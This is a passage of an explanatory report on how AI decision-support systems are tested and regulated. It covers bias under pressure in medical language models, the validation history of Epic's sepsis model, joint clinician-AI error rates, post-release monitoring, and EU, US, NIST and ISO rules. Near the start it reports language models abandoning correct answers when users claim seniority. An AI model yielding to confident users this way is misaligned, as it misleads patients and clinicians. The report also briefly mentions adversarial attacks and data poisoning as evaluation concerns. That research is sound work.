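These models are now old, and part of the fall in accuracy may again be ordinary inconsistency between attempts. The added details were also not purely stereotypes. The boy now had a sibling with a different blood disorder and parents from a region where another answer option was common, and a careful doctor would consider both facts. Above all, Microsoft Research reports accuracy for all patients together, so the results don't show whether the attacks reduced accuracy more for one group. A tester could find out by adding the same details to cases with different stated identities and comparing the falls in accuracy.

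Other studies test identity and pressure separately, so they don't show whether pressure widens the gaps between groups. Pan, Jian and colleagues, who built the automated attacker DAS, changed 24.0% of the models' recommendations by altering the patient's identity and 81.1% by adding a sentence that invited a common error of judgement, such as deferring to authority. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested emergency triage for robustness to missing data and, separately, for differences across sex and race. In a separate run of the GPT-5 study, Omar and colleagues inserted a fabricated medical detail into cases, and the model accepted or elaborated on it 65% of the time.

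*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* argues that tests of accuracy and parity can't detect a model's tendency to give in to confident users. It cites a benchmark in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%, most often when the user claimed to be a senior doctor. If patients from some groups are more likely to challenge advice, or to be accompanied by someone who does, this weakness could cause unequal errors even in a model that ignores identity. The benchmark figures don't compare groups, so this remains a hypothesis.

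To test whether stress affects groups differently, a researcher has to vary identity and stress together. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* offers a suitable design. The study varies race, sex, barriers to care and anchoring (a remark that steers the model towards a particular judgement) in the same cases, and compares the model's advice with the urgency that doctors assigned. But it has only 30 basic scenarios, and detecting a combined effect takes a lot of data. Suppose two groups both have an error rate of 10% in normal conditions, and stress raises it to 15% in one group and 20% in the other. With separate cases for each combination of group and condition, a tester would need about 1,470 cases in each of the four combinations, or nearly 5,900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in the effect of stress.

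## Do test results hold once people use the system?

The Epic sepsis model performed much worse in a hospital than in its maker's tests. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals installed the model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of these involved sepsis.

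Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model correctly identified. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

### Why earlier tests looked better

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its start at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh considered this definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

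The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 3 pm and orders antibiotics, the score rises at 3:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 4 pm. A test that counts every score before 4 pm will credit the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. It treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

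| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Part of the drop may instead come from the model having less data early in a stay. Doctors also order lactate tests when they aren't sure a patient has sepsis. But such orders came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of sepsis cases, so an evaluation that ignores them mostly measures how well the model's predictions match the decisions of doctors who are already acting.

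### What later tests of the revised model found

Epic released a new version in 2022. It had begun work on that version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection.

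*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the new version in live use across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each health system had tuned the model locally. To compare them, the researchers chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis |
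|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis. Results still differ widely between sites. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but more false alarms per true alarm than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. Thresholds set at one site also don't carry over to others. Michigan would miss far more than 40% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold.

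The model did worse at sites with more complex patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the old version, with weaker results in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The 60% sensitivity at Michigan also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 42%.

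All these figures count one result per patient stay, but staff receive alerts one at a time. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

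The per-patient method is lenient because it uses the highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis and discards false alarms from earlier in the patient's stay. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting further alerts for 8 hours after each alert. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. Their preprint covers one regional system and a version without local tuning. The per-prediction AUC at Wong's four sites was higher, between 0.75 and 0.85.

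The definition of sepsis changes the result too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. With Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. An AUC of 0.75 is still much better than the old version's 0.47, though the hospitals and definitions differ.

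Even a correct alert may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Median warning times at Wong's four sites ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset. An alert 4 hours before onset counts as early, but it would come 3 hours after the average time these clinicians recommended starting antibiotics.

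### The error rate of a person and a system together

A sepsis score doesn't treat anyone, so the error rate that matters to patients belongs to the clinician and the system together. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 10% of cases. The clinician corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct advice. The share of wrong decisions is then

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.05 + 0.027 = 7.7%

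In general, if the system's error rate is e, the clinician corrects a share c of the wrong advice and wrongly overrides a share o of the right advice, the joint error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The clinician using the system makes errors in 7.7% of cases, compared with 10% for the system alone. But if the clinician would have made errors in only 7% of cases without the system, using it increased errors. A trial therefore needs to compare clinicians with the system, clinicians without it, and the system alone.

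A more accurate system may need a different kind of review. If the system's error rate falls to 2% and the clinician behaves as before, the joint error rate is 3.9%, nearly double the system's own, because most of the clinician's changes now replace right advice with wrong advice. But c and o would probably change as well, and a laboratory test of the software alone can't measure either.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

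Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of one's own judgement, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. It lowers c. If the clinician in the first example corrected only 20% of the wrong advice, the joint error rate would be 10.7%, higher than the system's error rate alone. People can also overlook a sick patient because no alert went off.

In a 2025 experiment, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers made the advice wrong in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, even though they could ignore the advice and consult other sources. If the altered cases account for the whole difference, the wrong advice lowered scores on those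 cases by about 23 percentage points.

The experiment was small and used written cases. Advice that is wrong half the time is also unusual, and doctors who notice several errors may become suspicious. They might catch an even smaller share of the errors from a system that is right 95% of the time.

Because of alert fatigue, making the software more sensitive can lead hospital staff to act on fewer true cases. Staff who see many false or unnecessary alerts begin to ignore alerts, including true ones. Suppose an alert detects 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 90% of alerts. They will act on 54% of the cases. If the hospital lowers the threshold to detect 80% of cases, but the extra false alarms mean that staff act on only 60% of alerts, they will act on 48% of the cases.

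### When patients ask the questions

Members of the public have less knowledge to help them correct a system, and they also have to decide what to tell it. In a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK a set of medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

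When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Communication between users and models failed at two points. Users often left out important symptoms, and the models then named a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. The models also usually suggested several conditions, so users had to choose among them, and many left the right one out of their final answer. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

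The participants were acting out scenarios, so people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. These models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. A higher score on complete written cases would not show that it does, because those cases already include the important facts.

### Trials in which support helped

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening had the opposite outcome. More than 100,000 women took part. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

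The software received the whole image, so nobody had to choose which facts to give it. Its task was narrow, and trained radiologists made the decisions. These differences make the result plausible, but the trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

A weak model can help too if the hospital organises the response well. Tarabichi and colleagues tested the original Epic model on 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's sepsis warning for a randomly chosen group of patients, but it was hidden for the rest. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it.

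Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* presents the MetroHealth research as showing that sepsis warnings reach clinicians before symptoms become visible. Faster treatment doesn't establish that, because a warning can also prompt staff to act on symptoms they have already seen. The pharmacists may also have sped up treatment, so a hospital without them might not get the same benefit from the same software.

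### Monitoring after release

A good trial result can go out of date if the hospital begins to treat different patients, changes how it records laboratory results, or installs a new version of the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUC fell to 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to the local data raised the AUC to 0.75.

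Pan and colleagues recommend treating a retrained model or a changed policy as a repair, recording which version handled each case, and checking whether failures become rarer afterwards. Without the version number, an operator might average a good month before an update with a bad month after it and miss the decline.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and detected no drift between mid-March and the end of August 2024. They used the same version of the model throughout, and the period did not include a winter, when flu and other infections change the mix of patients, so the result doesn't show how well the model would perform after an update or during an epidemic.

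Outcomes are often known only after a long delay. A hospital has to wait 30 days to confirm that a patient wasn't readmitted in that time, and a screening programme may wait two years for a missed cancer to appear. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so untreated cases weren't counted.

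While they wait, operators can watch the share of patients flagged, the share of missing laboratory values and how often staff override the advice. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though none of them measures errors.

Once outcomes are known, the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise in errors is more than chance. Testing every day at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, instead carries evidence forward from case to case. Suppose 5% of answers are normally wrong and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. The chart starts at zero and changes after each case:

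wrong answer: add ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69

right answer: subtract ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054

The total never goes below zero. It tends to fall at a 5% error rate and rise at 10%. If the alarm is set at 4, six wrong answers in a row would trigger it. A lasting rise in the error rate to 10% would typically trigger it after 150 to 200 cases, while false alarms would occur only once every few thousand cases. If outcomes arrive a month late, the alarm will also be a month late.

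### When advice changes the outcome

A system can appear less accurate when people act on its advice and prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors respond to the alert and prevent 80 of those cases, only 120 of the flagged patients will develop sepsis. The share of correct alerts will appear to fall from 20% to 12%, and an automatic monitor might report a fault.

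The bias can also make the system look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the patient now counts as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Retraining the model on such records would teach it to repeat its earlier predictions.

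Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version replaced an older alert, and nothing else in the workflow changed. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but errors in opposite directions could still cancel out in the overall rate.

Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids the problem because nobody acts on the scores, but it can't show whether the alerts help. To test that, a hospital can show alerts for a random group of patients and hide them for the rest, as MetroHealth did. Withholding alerts becomes harder once staff depend on them. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals were already using the model in patient care.

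### Which laboratory measures predict results in use?

The AUC is the laboratory measure with the most follow-up evidence. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared Epic's figures with those from 22 outside studies of its prediction models. The five models with more than one outside study were:

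| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The developer's figure was a good guide to the average for the deterioration model and a fair one for the readmission model, but not for the other three. Even the deterioration model's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across groups of patients, with the lowest figure coming from a study of patients with COVID-19. For the revised sepsis model, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, close to the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found. The new definition and local tuning may partly explain the closer agreement, but the studies don't separate their effects.

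A silent test, which runs the model on a hospital's own patients without showing staff the output, should predict live performance better than the developer's figure because it reflects the hospital's records and how common the condition is there. The variation in results between hospitals supports this, but only indirectly. A direct check would compare silent and live results for the same model in the same hospital.

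A high AUC has not been shown to predict benefit to patients. The original sepsis model sped up treatment at MetroHealth despite its poor AUC. The study by Wong and colleagues found a much better AUC but was not designed to measure any effect on deaths.

The link between test results and performance in use is even weaker for language models. In Bean and colleagues' study, neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients reliably predicted how well real people would do with the models. The consistency, robustness, attack and disclosure rates in the earlier sections come mostly from benchmarks and simulated work, and the researchers who measured them did not track the same systems in use to see whether better scores led to fewer wrong decisions.

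## What do laws and standards require to be tested and reported?

None of the main laws and standards for AI decision support sets a maximum error rate. Most require developers to test certain things and describe the results, and leave the developer or the buyer to decide whether the results are good enough. This was the position on 7 October 2026:

| Instrument | What it covers | Numerical limit | Who checks | Status |
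|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, bias in data | None | The provider for most uses, an outside certifier for most medical devices | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Which software counts as a medical device | None | The FDA, for devices only | Current, not binding |
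| US health-IT transparency rule | Facts about predictive models, including validity and fairness tests | None | Certifiers of health record software | Applied from January 2025, repeal proposed in December 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection rates in hiring, by sex and by race or ethnicity | None | An independent auditor and the city | In force |
| NIST framework and drafts | Whatever the organisation chooses | None | Nobody | Voluntary |
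| ISO/IEC standards | Methods for testing robustness and bias | None | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Voluntary |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places most of its testing duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and software that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It covers ordinary faults as well as attacks such as the poisoning of training data. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, the conditions that could lower it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights. None of these articles requires a measured disclosure rate.

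A company that declares a sensitivity of 60% for a sepsis alert could therefore comply, if 60% is appropriate for the purpose. The Act sets no method for deciding that and leaves such details to European standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirement that standard covers.

Those standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives this as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that many of the technical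 standards and guidelines are still in development. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after release, which could leave providers only three months before the first deadline.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore still buy an old sepsis model in 2031 that had never met Article 15, although medical device law would apply.

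To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a lender needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The EU now lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data won't do. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The rule doesn't require providers of systems outside the high-risk category, or organisations that only use a system, to look for bias.

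### American rules for hospitals and banks

US law exempts some clinical software from medical device rules if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA explains how it interprets these conditions and states that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

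Developers of exempt software don't have to show the FDA how often it is wrong. The exemption relies on the professional to catch errors, which is a weak safeguard given the evidence on automation bias.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, required makers of certified health record software to show hospitals 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including the results of tests for validity and fairness. However, the maker may state that no information is available about tests on outside data. This is a serious gap, as the original Epic sepsis model showed. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. If a repeal takes effect, hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

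Banking also has a gap. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies issued guidance on managing the risks of statistical models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves banks to cover these under their broader risk management (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). A bank's conventional credit score can therefore fall under more specific guidance than a language-model agent that prepares the same loan application.

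### What NIST and ISO/IEC offer

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists reliability as a basic property of trustworthy AI, but a company can follow the framework without reaching any particular score.

Two drafts from 2026 go into more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, which covers tests that software can run and score. The draft gives advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, contains the statistical methods of Keller and colleagues.

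Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on capability. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but the Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The group also wants evaluators to publish full records of what an agent did, since final scores don't show which rules the agent broke.

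The second draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation more broadly. NIST published it in August 2026 and closed the comment period on 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for designing an evaluation to suit one organisation's goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. A hospital with a sepsis alert might apply them like this:

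1. **Articulate and organise.** The hospital decides what it needs to know, such as whether the alert finds sepsis before the staff do.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses measures and builds tests that answer the question. Here it would count only the alerts that came before the first order for antibiotics or a lactate test.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the results.
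4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results support, what the tests left out, and whether to use the alert.

The second stage would have exposed the main weakness in the early evaluations of the Epic model. But a flexible method also lets an organisation choose questions that its system will answer well, and a voluntary framework does not prevent this.

NIST is also writing "zero drafts", early proposals that it will submit to private standards bodies. One covers public documentation of models and data, and another covers testing. Both could change considerably before they become standards.

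ISO and IEC have published standards on robustness and bias, which mainly describe methods. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 divides robustness tests for neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical ones. A statistical test measures performance on altered inputs, much as the flip-rate studies did. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods in detail. In a formal test, the tester tries to prove that a property holds for every input within a range, for example that no change of up to 0.2°C in a patient's temperature can turn an alert off. Such a proof is stronger than any sample, but it covers only the range and type of change the tester specified, and it is rarely practical for a large language model.

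ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes sources of bias and ways to compare groups, including selection rates and error rates. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to reduce bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers. The measures used to compare groups can conflict, so if a developer reports only that it followed these documents, readers can't tell which rates are equal across groups.

A third kind of standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an outside auditor certify how a company manages AI. Hsu and colleagues point out that the certificate does not cover how any particular agent behaves.

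### A law that requires bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule, but the city law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the city law, though the figure could help someone sue under other laws.

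The audit measures selection rates and doesn't test whether the software judged qualified candidates correctly, so a program that picked applicants at random would probably do very well on it.

Compliance seems to have been poor. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because some had no such software and employers decide for themselves whether theirs is covered. An employer with an unfavorable audit has a reason to decide that its software isn't covered. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, compared with the one the city had found.

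### Incident reports

Laws can also require organisations to report failures after release. Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it finds that the system caused or probably caused the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the user of the system learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for widespread breaches of the law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

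For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries go through the existing reporting system for devices.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement affects only Chapter III of the Act. But Chapter III defines high-risk systems, so on a literal reading the reporting duty has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not appear until 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

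Medicine and aviation have much older systems:

| | AI Act, Article 73 | US medical device reports | US Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must, others may | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily |
| What they file | Incidents that led to serious harm | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | Safety problems, including near misses |
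| What the public sees | Article 73 requires no publication | A database without the names of patients | A database without names |

If an AI system recommended ten times the right dose and a pharmacist noticed in time, the error would not be a serious incident under the AI Act because nobody was harmed. In the US, a device manufacturer might have to report it as a malfunction. Aviation's voluntary reporting system is designed to collect equivalent near misses. NASA runs that system for the regulator and removes identifying details, and people who report promptly get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. The Princeton University group recommends structured reporting of this kind for AI. It would be most useful if it included near misses, because they are more common than injuries and reveal many of the same faults.

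None of the three systems can give a failure rate by itself. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

Suppose one triage tool is the subject of 12 incident reports in a year and another is the subject of 4. If the first handled 600,000 patients and the second 50,000, their rates were 2 and 8 reports per 100,000 patients. Article 73 doesn't require providers to report the number of uses, so a regulator who saw only the reports would be more concerned about the first tool, even though the second had four times the rate.

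Even when the number of uses is known, reports per patient don't measure failures per patient. If staff notice 40% of the first tool's serious errors and report a quarter of those, its 12 reports represent about 120 errors. An honest hospital that trains staff to notice errors will report more of them and may look worse than a careless one. For similar reasons, the FDA warns that its device reports can't be used to calculate or compare rates. Aviation has meaningful accident rates because accidents are hard to hide, investigators record them separately, and airlines report their flight hours.

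Silent failures are the hardest to detect. If the software fails to issue an alert and the patient dies, staff may never connect the death with the software, so the reporting deadline never starts. Regular checks on a random sample of cases can find such errors, and because the number of cases checked is known, the results can be used to estimate how often the errors occur.

### From measurements to a release decision

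In a September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a way to turn test results into a decision about one AI agent in one bank. The group includes a former acting head of the US national bank regulator and MLCommons, the nonprofit behind the MLPerf benchmarks. MLCommons would also sponsor the scheme.

The bank first makes a limited claim that a test could disprove, stating how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For example, the claim might be that a loan agent gathers documents for personal loans at one bank, can't move money, and waits for a person's approval before it changes a record.

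The bank must then show that this description is true in practice. If staff approve nearly everything without reading it, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as working more independently than its settings suggest. A tester can check for this by inserting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the staff catch. This measures the human part of the joint error rate.

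Before running the tests, the bank sets a minimum, or floor, for each measure. The scheme deliberately has no composite score, and failing a single safety floor blocks approval, however good the average is. The example below uses invented floors and results for two loan agents.

| Measure | Floor | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| Cases right in all five runs | 80% | 95% | 85% |
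| Failures disclosed | 75% | 95% | 80% |
| Attacks resisted | 95% | 80% | 97% |
| Average of the four | None | 92% | 89% |

Agent A has the better average, but one attack in five succeeds against it, so the bank should reject it. Agent B meets every minimum, but its measured results must also be precise enough. If it resisted 97 of 100 test attacks, its true resistance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. At the same 97% rate, testers would need about 460 attacks to put the whole range above 95%, which Bellibatlu and colleagues require before they call a result a pass.

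A bank that sets many floors and uses small tests will often reject good systems. For example, a good system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent floors has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. With the same effort, it is better to set fewer floors and use larger tests.

The scheme also grades the evidence behind a claim. At level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at level 3, an independent assessor does. The overall level is the lowest level of any part of the claim. For example, if an outsider has verified the agent's permitted actions but the bank has only described the controls, the agent remains at level 1.

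Approval lasts for a limited period and ends sooner if something important changes, such as the system getting a new model that may behave differently or a new power to send payments. This applies Pan and colleagues' point that evidence goes out of date. But the scheme doesn't cover fairness, so a bank would need separate minimum standards for differences between groups of applicants.

### Should the law set numerical limits?

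The Princeton University group argues that numerical limits for AI, similar to aviation's reliability targets, would connect evaluation with decisions about release. Numerical limits also make a rule easier to enforce. A regulator can prove that a system missed more than 20% of sepsis cases on an agreed test, but would find it much harder to prove that its accuracy was not "appropriate". Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding after the test that whatever it achieved was enough.

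Opponents reply that developers will aim for the test instead of its purpose. Marks reports that the TEVV-Athlon draft warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. For example, a sepsis alert could meet any minimum sensitivity by going off for every patient. Adding a limit on false alarms would prevent this. Hidden test cases that change regularly, which Hsu and colleagues propose for comparisons between banks, make it harder to train a system on the test.

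The other objection is that the measurements aren't settled enough to put into law. Results can depend heavily on choices such as how to score cheating or which definition of sepsis to use. A legal limit that didn't specify these choices would be easy to meet without making a system more reliable. A single limit on false alarms would also suit some hospitals badly, because prevalence differs between them.

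These objections are strong against one national number for all decision support, but much weaker against a rule that requires each operator to publish its own limits before testing and to publish its definition of failure, the exposure and the results. An operator could still choose lenient limits, but patients, customers and regulators could see that it had.
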